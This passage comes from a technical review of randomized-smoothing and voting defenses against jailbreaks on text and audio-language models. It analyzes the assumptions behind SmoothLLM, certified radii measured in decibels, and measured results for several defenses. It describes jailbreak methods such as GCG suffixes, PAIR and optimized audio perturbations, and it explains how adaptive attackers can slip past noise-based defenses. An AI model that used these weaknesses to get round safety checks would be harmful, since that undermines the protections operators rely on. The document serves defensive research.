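2. It replaces each chosen character with a random one from an alphabet of v characters, which differs from the old one with probability (v − 1)/v. Adding up all the cases in which at least k suffix characters really change gives α, the probability that one copy gets a harmless answer.
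3. The copies are independent, and harmful answers win only with more than half the votes. The defense therefore works if at least half of the N copies get harmless answers, which has a probability of

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

The preprint has C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i) in the first step. This must be a misprint, since the probabilities would not generally add up to one. The last step is the same binomial vote used for refusal, with α equal to one minus the per-copy rate.

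The result depends heavily on k, the number of suffix characters that must change for the attack to fail. Suppose a prompt has 168 characters, the average for Llama-2, including a 95-character suffix, and SmoothLLM uses an alphabet of 100 characters and ten copies. If k = 8 and SmoothLLM changes 5 percent of the prompt, it picks eight positions, and all eight have to land in the suffix. The chance that a single copy breaks the attack, α, is then below 1 percent, and the vote almost never stops the attack. If SmoothLLM changes 10 percent, α rises to 78 percent and the vote stops the attack 99 percent of the time. An operator looking at an incoming prompt doesn't know k, or even whether there is a suffix.

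Taken literally, the assumption is also very demanding, because it applies to every string that differs from the suffix in at least k places, including any other suffix that works for the same request. If two working suffixes differ in k or more characters, neither is k-unstable. But random changes are very unlikely to turn one working suffix into another, so knowing how often random changes break the attack would be enough for SmoothLLM.

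### How attacks fade as characters change

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured this. They started from 500 harmful prompts, attacked Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B with GCG and PAIR, and then changed characters in the attacks, either at scattered positions or in one continuous block. Under the k-unstable assumption, the attack success rate should drop to zero at some number of changes. Instead it fell roughly exponentially and leveled off above zero. They fitted the success rate after i changes with the curve

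a·e^(−bi) + c.

For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, a was 0.292, b was 0.376 and c was 0.013. The decline would be exponential if every change had the same independent chance of hitting a character that the attack needs. Here that chance would be about 31 percent. The constant c is the success rate that remains however many characters change.

Changing a block of characters, which can miss the important ones, produced a slower decline and a floor of 4.3 percent. The two curves should agree at zero changes, but they start at about 31 and 21 percent, so the fits are probably unreliable for very few changes. The decline was generally slower for PAIR's fluent prompts than for GCG's, and the floor was higher. Some of the floor may come from the jailbreak detector, since Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the floor varies with how the detector handles each model's answers.

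They therefore propose a weaker assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, among random copies with at least k changed suffix characters, a share of at most ε still jailbreaks the model. With X as the number of changed positions that fall in the suffix, the per-copy defense probability is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k).

This bound pessimistically counts every copy with fewer than k changes as a success for the attacker. Setting ε = 0 restores the original assumption. That assumption makes the defense probability too high because it leaves out the attacks that survive, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it overly conservative.

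### Checking the worked case

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, an organization wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 with at least 95 percent probability and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve reaches 5 percent at 5.49 changes, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the 240. They conclude that ten copies are usually enough.

That is correct, but ten is far more than the target requires. On average, ten of the 24 changes fall in the suffix, and the chance that at least six do is 0.978. Multiplying by 0.95 gives α ≥ 0.929, and the binomial sum then gives these lower bounds:

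| Number of copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense probability | 92.9% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.998% |

Two copies already meet the target, and they do better than three because a tie counts as a success for the defense. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also give a tighter bound, which uses the fitted curve for copies with fewer than six changes and puts even a single copy at just under 95 percent. Their formula leaves out the chance that a random replacement matches the old character, but including it would lower α only from 0.929 to 0.927.

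The bigger problem is that ε is defined for a single suffix, but the 5 percent is an average over many. The binomial formula isn't valid for such an average, as it wasn't for refusal rates. If 5 percent of the suffixes always survived the changes and the rest never did, ten copies would stop 95 percent of attacks, not 99.998 percent. An operator would have to measure ε for each suffix.

### From changed characters to a noise level

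(k, ε)-instability counts changed characters, but a similar count isn't useful for a waveform because Gaussian noise alters practically all of the 80,000 samples in a five-second request. The amount of noise depends on σ instead, so the natural counterpart is to assume that, at noise level σ, this attack succeeds on each copy with probability at most ε. The per-copy defense probability is then at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05 and eleven copies, the chance of a harmful majority is at most 0.0006 percent.

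In the text version, once the operator knows how an attack fades with each changed character, they can use the formula to predict what happens at other prompt lengths and other values of q. The audio version has no such prediction step. The operator measures the per-copy rate and uses the binomial sum to convert it into the result of a vote.

The measured rate also applies to only one noise level. More noise does not always make a harmful answer less likely, as the results for SpeechGPT showed, so an operator who raises σ has to measure the rate again.

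Measuring one recording takes fairly little compute. If 59 noised copies of an attack produce no harmful answer, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a noised copy producing one is below 5 percent. But that estimate extends to other recordings only insofar as they resemble the one tested.

### When the assumption fails

Some attacks violate the assumption even when they aren't designed to. In a fluent jailbreak prompt, the meaning of the whole text conveys the harmful request, so changing a few characters does not remove it. Breaking the attack can then take more changes than SmoothLLM makes, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

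Pratap and colleagues tested this on six open models. The average attack success rate was 13.3 percent without a defense and 15.2 percent with SmoothLLM. Four models refused all 100 prompts without a defense, and three of them still did with SmoothLLM. On Granite 4.1, the rate fell from 56 to 49 percent, which could easily be chance. On Phi-4, it rose from 24 to 38 percent, a difference that chance would produce only about 3 percent of the time. Pratap and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the changed characters left the request intact while disturbing the surface text on which Phi-4's refusals depended. A spoken request wrapped in a story could be similarly robust to noise, since any copy that the model can still understand carries the same story.

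An adaptive attacker can deliberately violate the assumption by searching for a perturbation that works on most noised copies, not only on the clean recording. Suppose the operator measured that known attacks succeed on 5 percent of noised copies, but a new attack succeeds on 70 percent. A vote among eleven copies would then stop the new attack about 8 percent of the time, not the estimated 99.999 percent. The speech recognition experiments of Olivier and Raj suggest that such attacks may need a louder perturbation, but the estimate does not limit how loud the perturbation can be.

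Kumarappan and Mehrotra leave this attacker out. Their threat model is non-adaptive, meaning the attacker cannot see the random changes or adjust the suffix to them during a request. They acknowledge that someone could optimize against an approximation of the defense, as Robey and colleagues did without gaining anything. But a failed attack is weak evidence that a random defense is robust, because the randomness also hampers the attacker's search. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* makes this point using a stronger version of GCG with full access to the model. This attack reduced the robustness of most defenses without randomness to about zero, while SmoothLLM held in 62 to 68 percent of cases. The paper argues that even those figures greatly overstate SmoothLLM's robustness, since an ordinary suffix such as "do not answer this question" can change a safety detector's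 verdict.

### Estimate or certificate

These estimates are useful because they apply to attacks that people actually use, including suffixes many times longer than any region guarantee covers. They also need few copies per request, because the operator has done most of the sampling beforehand. But a radius certificate has to establish the majority from the incoming request's own votes. Pratap and colleagues calculate that, at their 95 percent confidence level, even a unanimous vote needs six copies before its lower bound exceeds one half, and a useful radius takes many more. They also favor stating the assumption formally, so that an operator can test it before relying on the defense.

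Calling the result a certificate is harder to justify. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* describes certified defenses as offering provable guarantees over an explicitly specified set of perturbations. Fragile attacks are specified only by how the model reacts to them, so measuring a property that doesn't depend on the model, such as a perturbation's length, can't show whether the perturbation belongs to the set. Park and colleagues add that a radius applies in the space where the operator adds the noise, so a radius for the waveform does not apply to features computed from it.

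| Guarantee | What it assumes | What it promises | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | Fixed noise distribution, model and judge | The most probable label stays the same for every perturbation shorter than R | A perturbation longer than R |
| k-unstable | The attack always fails after k changes | A calculated chance of stopping that attack | A variant that survives k changes |
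| (k, ε)-unstable, or a per-copy rate of at most ε | The attack rarely survives the noise | A minimum chance of stopping that attack | An attack that survives more often, by design or by its nature |

For small perturbations, an operator can prove that an attack is fragile. If an assistant refuses 99 percent of the noised copies of a clean recording, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that any perturbation shorter than 0.68σ, including an adaptive one, succeeds on at most 5 percent of noised copies. For larger perturbations, the operator has to test particular attacks to support the 5 percent figure.

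An operator can still draw a precise conclusion from such tests. Suppose 300 recordings, drawn at random from one attack method's output, all have measured per-copy rates below 5 percent. If the measurements are accurate, the operator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the method's recordings have rates of 5 percent or more. This conclusion holds only for the model, judge and noise level tested, and a new attack method would need its own test.

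## How large a change in the sound a certificate covers

A certified radius is a distance between two recordings, in the units of their samples, and does not tell a listener how loud a perturbation may be. Park and colleagues convert it to decibels by comparing the radius R with the Euclidean length ‖x‖ of the recording. At the edge of the certificate, the signal-to-noise ratio is

20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / R).

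The certificate covers every perturbation with a higher ratio, meaning every quieter one, so a lower figure is a stronger guarantee.

### A five-second request

The noise changes each of the 80,000 samples in a five-second request by a typical amount σ, so its Euclidean length is about √80,000 σ, or 283σ. If all 1,000 noised copies lead to a refusal, the certified radius is about 2.46σ. The largest perturbation covered is therefore about 115 times smaller than the defender's noise, or 41 decibels quieter. If the noise is 10 decibels quieter than the speech, which is a loud hiss, the certificate covers only perturbations at least 51 decibels quieter than the speech, or at most 0.3 percent of its amplitude.

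The gap is so wide because the proof depends only on the noise in the direction of the perturbation. The noise in that direction has a typical size of σ, so a perturbation of 2.46σ is larger. But the model has to recognize the speech despite noise in all 80,000 directions.

For a recording of d samples, the ratio at the edge of the certificate is the noise's own signal-to-noise ratio plus

10 log₁₀ d − 20 log₁₀(R/σ).

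The first term makes certificates weaker for longer requests. The table assumes 1,000 unanimous copies and noise at 10 decibels.

| Length of request | Covered perturbation compared with the noise | Covered signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 34 dB quieter | 44 dB or higher |
| 5 seconds | 41 dB quieter | 51 dB or higher |
| 30 seconds | 49 dB quieter | 59 dB or higher |
| 60 seconds | 52 dB quieter | 62 dB or higher |

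Each doubling of the request's length lowers the level of change the certificate covers by three decibels. The vote count matters less. With 10,000 unanimous copies instead of 1,000, the level would rise by only 2.3 decibels, and with ten dissenting votes among 1,000 it would fall by 1.9.

Cohen and colleagues considered a similar problem with high-resolution images, where the same radius is spread over more numbers. They showed that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise, because a classifier can average each block of four pixels and recover the smaller image with the original amount of noise. The radius then doubles as well. A higher sampling rate likewise allows more noise in a recording, since the model can average neighboring samples, but a longer request does not, because the extra seconds contain new words and do little to make the earlier ones easier to hear.

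Some known attacks are quiet enough to fall inside these limits. The perturbations that Peri and colleagues optimized against undefended speech models had average ratios of 62 to 68 decibels. For a five-second request, noise at 21 decibels would cover a perturbation at 62 if the assistant refused every noised copy. The attacks on Whisper, at 35 to 45 decibels, would require noise between −6 and 4 decibels. At −6 decibels, the noise has twice the amplitude of the speech. Attackers facing an undefended model have no reason to make a perturbation louder than necessary, so these figures do not show how loud an attack on a smoothed assistant would be.

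### The same radius can sound different

The certificate covers both a faint hiss throughout the recording and a much louder click, because Euclidean length adds up the change over the whole recording regardless of when it happens. Suppose the speech in the five-second example has an amplitude of 0.1, which makes the noise level σ about 0.032 and the radius about 0.078. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of that length evenly can change each sample by 0.00028, about nine of the smallest steps in a 16-bit recording. If the attacker instead puts all of it into ten milliseconds, each sample there can change by 0.006, which is only 24 decibels below the average level of the speech.

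Cohen and colleagues illustrate the same point with images, where a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

The radius also does not account for how hearing works. Speech can mask another sound close to it in time and frequency, so a listener may miss a perturbation during a loud vowel but notice one of the same magnitude during a pause. A certificate treats the two alike, and no single radius separates inaudible perturbations from audible ones.

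### What Park and colleagues measured

Park and colleagues examined these issues on two public collections. Speech Commands contains one-second clips of spoken keywords, and ESC-50 contains five-second clips of environmental sounds. They scaled all clips to the same average amplitude, trained a small classifier for each collection, and certified each clip using 10,000 noised copies.

With σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 on both collections, which corresponds to 83.98 decibels for the keywords and 90.97 for the environmental sounds. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the energy of the waveforms. Since the average amplitude was the same, the difference comes entirely from clip length. The environmental clips are five times as long, so they have five times the energy, which adds 10 log₁₀ 5 ≈ 6.99 decibels.

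At the highest noise level, σ = 0.02, the medians improved to 65.92 and 72.91 decibels. Even the better figure, 65.92, covers only perturbations about 2,000 times smaller in amplitude than the signal. The reported figures imply an average signal amplitude of one, so this noise was still fairly quiet, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 decibels. The share of keyword clips with a correct label and a nonzero radius stayed between 92.1 and 92.7 percent across the four noise levels, so the keyword classifier could probably have tolerated more noise and reached larger radii. On environmental sounds, the share fell from 68.7 to 65.5 percent.

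### Processing after the noise

Audio software often changes a recording before a model receives it, for example by capping samples at a fixed limit (clipping) or rescaling the recording to a standard loudness. If this happens after the noise is added, the theorem still holds, because it allows any function to follow the noise. The certificate then applies to the processing and the classifier together, so an operator who certifies a system with clipping and deploys it without clipping has no guarantee.

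Park and colleagues found that clipping after adding the noise lowered the share of keyword clips with a correct label and a nonzero radius from 92.25 to 80.05 percent. For environmental sounds, the share fell from 68.7 to 53.7 percent. The combined effect of noise and clipping was 231 to 272 times as large as that of the noise alone. This combined effect was more than half the length of the recordings, so the clipping must have heavily distorted the sounds as well as the noise. This distortion probably caused the loss of accuracy.

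The paper reports an even larger factor, about 351, for rescaling each noisy clip to restore its original peak. That is hard to reconcile with its formula, since such quiet noise hardly moves the peak and the rescaling should change almost nothing. Rescaling every clip to a peak of one would explain the figure. Restoring the original average amplitude had almost no effect. The paper's derivation shows that clipping and peak rescaling change only the certified function and leave the set of perturbations that the certificate covers the same, yet the paper concludes that the set changes.

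Cleaning the audio after adding noise can also help. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) used a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise, to clean recordings before a speech-command classifier processed them. Certified accuracy was over 5 percent higher than with the baselines. The certificate still covers changes to the waveform, because the noise is added there. A good denoiser may let the operator add more noise.

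Because such choices change what a radius means, Park and colleagues recommend that every audio certificate come with:

- the representation it applies to, such as the waveform or a set of features
- the point at which the system adds the noise
- the rule for setting the volume
- the radius, both as a raw number and in decibels relative to the signal
- any processing after the noise

They advise first choosing the kind of disturbance the application has to tolerate, and then the representation. For sounds added to a recording, they recommend adding noise to the waveform at a fixed volume, with no processing afterwards. Their experiments set the volume from the clean clip, but an assistant has only the incoming recording, which may already contain an attack. If the assistant rescales that recording before adding noise, the radius applies to the distance between the rescaled versions.

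### Adding noise to features

The operator can also add noise to the features that a model computes from the sound. Park and colleagues added it to the logarithm of the sound's strength in each of 64 frequency bands. With σ = 0.02, 68.42 percent of environmental sounds had a correct label and a nonzero radius, compared with 65.53 percent for noise on the waveform. For keywords, the share was slightly lower with noise on the features, at 91.59 percent compared with 92.10 percent. We can't tell from these percentages which system resists attacks better, because one radius covers changes to the features and the other covers changes to the waveform.

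Raising the amplitude in a nearly silent band from 0.0001 to 0.001 is as large a change on a logarithmic scale as raising it from 0.1 to 1 in a loud band. An attacker can therefore change the features a lot with a sound that hardly changes the waveform. The features also discard information, so different waveforms can have identical features. So a ball around the features does not correspond to any ball around the recording.

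Adding noise to a compressed representation of the sound instead of the waveform lets a certificate cover a larger change relative to the noise, because the noise is spread over fewer numbers. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) defends a model that turns each second of sound from 24,000 samples into 6,400 numbers. If 1,000 noised copies of a five-second request all produce the same vote, the largest covered change is 37 decibels below the noise in this representation, compared with 43 for the waveform. If an encoder summarized the whole request in 1,000 numbers, the gap would shrink to 22 decibels.

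This larger relative radius applies only to changes in the features. To turn it into a guarantee about sound, we need an upper limit on how much the encoder can magnify a change. If the encoder magnifies changes at most fourfold, a feature radius of 0.6 guarantees a waveform radius of 0.15. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated this factor from sample recordings, so their conversion to loudness is not proven. An attacker would look for the unusual directions in which the encoder magnifies changes most, and a sample of recordings can easily miss these.

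Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, avoid this conversion by adding noise to the input, an image in their experiments, and averaging the resulting features. Their theorem limits how far the averaged features can turn away from the clean ones when someone perturbs the input. It measures the angle by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Let S be the average similarity between noisy and clean features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The similarity then stays at 0.5 or higher for any input perturbation up to a length of

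σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)).

If the average similarity under noise is 0.9, S is 0.95 and this radius is 0.97σ. The guarantee is about the input, so it again depends on σ and on the number of samples. It also limits only how much the features change. Xia and colleagues extend it to tasks that compare features by cosine similarity, such as matching images to captions, but a language model that reads the features could still switch from refusing to complying while the similarity stays above 0.5.

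### Changes outside the ball

Many everyday changes to a recording leave the words intact but are far larger than the changes a certificate covers. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for several of them, treating the difference between the original and altered recordings as the perturbation. The certificate in the five-second example covers only ratios of 51 decibels or higher.

| Change | Signal-to-noise ratio of the difference |
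|---|---|
| An echo at a tenth of the speech's amplitude | 20 dB |
| Raising the volume by one decibel | 18 dB |
| Delaying a 500-hertz tone by one sample | 14 dB |
| The same words in another voice, equally loud | about −3 dB |

A certificate at 51 decibels covers a rise in volume of only about 0.02 decibels. If someone turns up the microphone further, the assistant may still refuse, but the certificate does not guarantee it. The operator can handle volume separately by scaling every recording to the same average amplitude before adding noise. Two copies of a request that differ only in volume then become identical, so a certificate for one also holds for the other.

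Differences in accent or wording are harder to remedy, and they account for the more successful attacks in Feng and colleagues' experiments. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certification is suited to bounded changes to the input of a single component, such as an image encoder, but current guarantees largely don't cover attacks on a model's safety behavior.

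### When the accompanying text changes too

A certificate for the sound alone does not cover changes to an accompanying typed message or document. The hybrid method of Delattre and colleagues allows for such changes, and their experiments with images indicate how much text a joint certificate can cover.

They tested LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for pairs of images and texts, on 400 pairs made from internet memes. The filter judged each text and each image safe alone but the pair unsafe. The attacker could perturb the image and append tokens to the text, hoping to make the filter call the pair safe. On the 100 pairs for which at least one method gave a nonzero guarantee, the average results were:

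| Certificate | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both together | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

Certifying image and text jointly weakens the guarantee only slightly when the attacker adds a single token. When the attacker can add five or more, hardly any pair has a certificate, even with an unchanged image. If the attacker can change tokens anywhere in the text, the joint guarantee averages 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone. Delattre and colleagues point out that one or two words are often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so no method could guarantee much more.

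The image radii depend on a very low threshold. The filter rejects a pair if the probability of an "unsafe" verdict is above 0.000046, or about one noised copy in 22,000. By the earlier threshold formula, this adds 3.9σ to the radius that a majority vote would give. If σ was 1, as in a related comparison in the paper, the threshold accounts for nearly all of the average radius of 3.99. A voice assistant with the same rule would refuse any harmless request that the filter wrongly flagged on more than about one noised copy in 22,000.

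### Worst-case guarantees and measured robustness

Defenders of certification reply that a certified radius is only a lower bound and a real model may resist much larger perturbations. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent gap between certified and measured robustness. The gap arises partly because the statistical estimates are cautious and partly because the theorem uses no information about the model except its vote shares.

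The gap between the certified radius and the smallest perturbation that succeeds varies. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed image classifier with perturbations larger than the certified radius, and succeeded for 17 percent of images at 1.5 times the radius and 53 percent at twice the radius. Doubling a perturbation makes it six decibels louder, so for about half the images the true limit was at most six decibels above the certified radius. If speech models behaved similarly, a certificate at 51 decibels would leave many requests open to attack at 45 decibels, where the perturbation is still very quiet.

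Delattre and colleagues obtained a more favorable result with their hybrid method. They allowed an adaptive attack three times the certified image radius, as well as the certified number of tokens. The attack raised the probability of a "safe" verdict to only about 77 percent, but needed more than 99.995 percent to get past the low threshold. The test used 20 examples, and 77 percent would have been enough to beat a majority vote.

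Shamsaie and Modarressi describe their certificate for speech as a lower bound that measured robustness far exceeds. They estimate that it covers perturbations up to about 26 decibels below the limit of audibility. In tests, their trained model resisted most attacks between 20 decibels below that limit and the limit itself. However, the tested model ran without smoothing, so the results do not show how much a smoothed version would resist beyond its certified radius.

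A certificate could come closer to the true limit if it used more information about the model. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues derive larger radii by bounding how quickly the classifier's scores can change as the input changes. This bound is often small for models trained on noisy data. Computing the tightest bound exactly is intractable for neural networks in general, and the available approximations often take a lot of computation or are very loose. An operator who can only query a model cannot compute a bound from its weights, and has to rely on the radius that the votes alone support.

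## What has been measured on speech models

A certificate covers only quiet perturbations, so it takes experiments to find out how a smoothed voice assistant copes with louder ones. Researchers have run several, but they use the word "smoothing" for three different defenses:

- adding noise to a recording once and answering that single noised copy
- training the model on noisy recordings, then running it with no added noise
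- answering many noised copies and voting on the results

Of the three, only the vote is randomized smoothing as Cohen and colleagues defined it. Most of the evidence on speech models concerns the other two. A search of the preprint server arXiv on December 6, 2026 found no study that tested a refusal vote on an audio-language model.

Peri and colleagues proposed answering a single noised copy of the request as a defense. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) and Djanibekov and colleagues used this method as a baseline for their own defenses. The table shows what each study tested.

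| Study | System | Defense tested |
|---|---|---|
| Olivier and Raj | Speech recognizers | One noised copy, training on noise, and a vote on words |
| Peri and colleagues | Four speech models built at Amazon | One noised copy |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | One noised copy, as a baseline |
| Jin and colleagues | Four open audio-language models | One noised copy, as a baseline |
| Su and colleagues | Models that take images | Clustering of ten answers |
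| Shamsaie and Modarressi | An assistant that listens while it speaks | Training on noise, plus a vote used only for certificates |

### One noised copy

Peri and colleagues add white noise to the incoming recording before the model answers it. They reasoned that random noise would mask the attacker's signal but have little effect on the speech encoder. Their 2024 models pair one speech encoder with two small language models, FlanT5 and Mistral. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on recordings with an optimized perturbation.

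| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FlanT5, pretrained on speech recognition | 90.9 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Mistral, same pretraining | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Mistral, same pretraining and extra safety training | 93.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Noise at 60 decibels is only slightly louder than the perturbations, yet it blocked more than 90% of the attacks that had worked. These perturbations may have been unusually easy to disrupt, because each attack ended as soon as it produced one harmful answer.

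The noise also made the models less helpful. On 100 harmless questions, the Mistral model with extra safety training gave 81 useful answers without noise, 73 with noise at 60 decibels and 69 at 30 decibels. The pretrained FlanT5 model's count fell from 42 to 35 and then to 30, a loss of more than a quarter, though Peri and colleagues call the impact minimal. They did not report helpfulness at 24 decibels, the loudest noise in the table.

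Djanibekov and colleagues found that adding noise performed notably worse than their defense, which replaces the internal activations that an attack disturbs most. But when they measured protection, they took the replacement activations from the clean version of each recording. A deployed assistant has no clean version and would have to estimate one with a denoiser. In the same tests, a denoiser alone raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5 to 99.2 percent.

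Jin and colleagues ran the broadest test of a single noised copy, with four models and six attacks. Three attacks use optimized sound, and the other three use persuasive wording or misleading examples. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, for each group of three.

| Model | Optimized sound, no defense | Optimized sound, one noised copy | Wording, no defense | Wording, one noised copy |
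|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 73.8 | 11.8 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 61.3 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 33.1 |
| Lyra-Base | 39.0 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.6 | 8.0 | 46.2 | 47.8 |

Noise made attacks on the sound much less effective in three of the four models, but it had almost no effect on attacks on the wording. Voting over noised copies would probably also do little against attacks on the wording.

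These success rates were measured on single noised copies, so they are per-copy averages and give a rough idea of what a vote could add. With noise, an optimized attack called AdvWave succeeded 3.7 percent of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 54.8 percent on LLaMA-Omni. If every attacked recording had the same rate, a vote among eleven copies would almost eliminate the attack on Qwen2-Audio but raise its success on LLaMA-Omni to about 63 percent. If instead the attack always worked on some recordings and never on the rest, the vote would change neither figure. Jin and colleagues did not report rates for individual recordings, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

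### Training on noise

Shamsaie and Modarressi studied an assistant modeled on Moshi, a speech-to-speech system that listens while it speaks. The assistant's microphone is always open, and it turns sound directly into spoken responses without a transcript that anyone could check. The attacks aimed to make the assistant comply with harmful requests, give a response the attacker chose, or fall silent.

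The perturbations stayed below the masking threshold, the level below which speech hides another sound from a listener. An attack's strength is measured in decibels relative to this threshold, so an attack at 0 decibels is at the edge of audibility and a negative figure means a quieter one.

The defense PALS (psychoacoustically aligned latent smoothing) adds noise only during training. The model processes a clean recording and a noisy version of it, and training penalizes any difference between the two sets of output probabilities. Some of the noise is added to the waveform, with more at frequencies where speech can mask louder noise. The rest is added to the compressed representation that the assistant computes from the waveform, mostly in the directions in which ordinary speech varies most. This training takes about 1.4 times as long as ordinary training. Afterwards, the assistant processes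 one copy of each recording, with no added noise.

The table compares PALS with other defenses against attacks at 0 decibels. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates in percent. The last is an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate the assistant's speech on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Defense | Harmful compliance | Chosen response | Silencing | Speech quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
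| None | 76.2 | 91.7 | 88.4 | 3.91 |
| Denoising the recording | 44.6 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 3.84 |
| Training with plain Gaussian noise | 33.0 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 3.78 |
| Input smoothing | 24.4 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 3.62 |
| Training on attacks | 15.8 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 3.70 |
| PALS training | 9.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 3.82 |

The jailbreak figures come from 520 harmful requests, and the margin of error for PALS is 2.5 percentage points, so its lead over training on attacks is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each answer three times, and the majority verdict was used. This vote reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency and does not involve noised copies of the recording. In an audit of 200 items, the judge scored 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

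Shamsaie and Modarressi measured silencing without a judge. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant was active for less than 5 percent of a ten-second period, so errors by Gemini can't explain the drop from 88.4 to 11.2 percent.

Attacks that aimed for a chosen response succeeded 8.3 percent of the time against the full defense. The rate rose to 13.6 percent with equal noise in every direction of the compressed representation, to 14.9 percent without the waveform noise, and to 12.7 percent without the penalty for differing outputs.

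The input smoothing row comes closest to a vote. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite Olivier and Raj's method, which votes on the words of transcripts, but they don't explain how they adapted it to an assistant that produces speech. They also don't give the number of noised copies or the rule for combining the answers. The 24.4 percent could therefore come from a vote, a single noised copy or something in between, so it can't be used as a measurement of refusal voting.

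### A vote over 1,000 draws

A separate version, PALS-Certify, does use voting. It makes 1,000 copies of a recording's compressed representation and adds fresh noise to each. The judge assigns each of the resulting responses to one of nine kinds of intent, and PALS-Certify takes the most common kind. Seferis and colleagues described the same judge-and-label construction for images.

The vote certified 47.0 percent of decisions at a radius of 0.5 in the compressed representation. At the noise level used, σ = 0.25, this radius requires the winning label to have a probability of at least 97.7 percent. With 1,000 draws, no more than nine may produce a different label, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius above 0.616. The paper also lists 31.5 percent for input smoothing at the same radius, but noise on the waveform gives a radius for the waveform, and the paper does not explain how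 this converts to a radius in the compressed representation.

The certificate's estimated limit is about −26 decibels, so it covers none of Shamsaie and Modarressi's attacks. The quietest attack, at −20 decibels, had about twice the amplitude of that limit, and the loudest, at 0 decibels, had about twenty times.

They report no attack success rates for the voting version. They also give one certified share for all nine kinds of response combined, so it is unclear how often the vote certified a refusal.

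### Which defenses researchers compare

Recent comparisons of defenses on audio-language models omit multi-copy voting. Jin and colleagues compared five defenses with their own, ALMGuard, which adds one fixed pattern, optimized in advance to trigger refusals, to selected frequency bands of every recording. The five were Gaussian noise, local smoothing, downsampling, a prompt reminding the model to be safe, and examples of refusals. Local smoothing evens out neighboring values within one recording and involves no vote. Averaged across all models and attacks, the attack success rate was 41.6 percent without a defense, 25.4 percent with Gaussian noise, 21.6 percent with examples of refusals and 14.6 percent with ALMGuard.

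Feng and colleagues list adding noise among the defenses for audio, citing Peri and colleagues and Su and colleagues, though Su and colleagues tested only images. In their own experiments, Feng and colleagues compared two other defenses, a classifier that screens incoming recordings and a prompt urging caution. The classifier cut the average attack success rate from 24.5 to 16.5 percent but raised false refusals from 17.1 to 30.7 percent. It hardly affected attacks that try many voices and accents, which still succeeded 44.1 percent of the time.

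Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared seven defenses on Qwen2-Audio, none of which uses random noise or voting. Their own defense detects signs of risk in the model's middle layers and strengthens the tendency to refuse in later ones. On three sets of attacks that it had not trained on, at most 0.8 percent of answers were unsafe, compared with 12.6 to 42.5 percent for the undefended model. False refusals rose by 5.3 percentage points.

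ALMGuard was among the defenses compared, and its results show how much a ranking depends on the choice of attacks. In tests by Jin and colleagues, it reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 52.5 to 16.1 percent. In tests by Liao and colleagues, it didn't help on any of the three sets, and on one the unsafe share rose from 16.7 to 22.7 percent. Those sets include disguised wording, several languages and multi-speaker conversations, whereas ALMGuard does best against optimized sound. A refusal vote that did well against optimized perturbations could also fail on such recordings.

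One of the sets came from *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers 12 audio-language models and 8 attacks and lets users add their own defenses. A researcher could use it to test a refusal vote alongside existing methods.

### Safe answers to misheard questions

Noise can lower the attack success rate by making the request hard to understand. When Peri and colleagues asked one model "What are the methods to launder money?", it explained how lending money works. The answer was harmless, but it was not a refusal, and the model might have complied if it had recognized the question correctly.

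Peri and colleagues labeled such answers "safe and irrelevant". They count an answer as a jailbreak only if it is both harmful and relevant, which keeps nonsense from counting as a successful attack but also means that every misheard request counts in the defense's favor. They report the share of relevant answers for clean recordings but only the attack success rate for noised copies, so their results don't separate refusals from misunderstandings.

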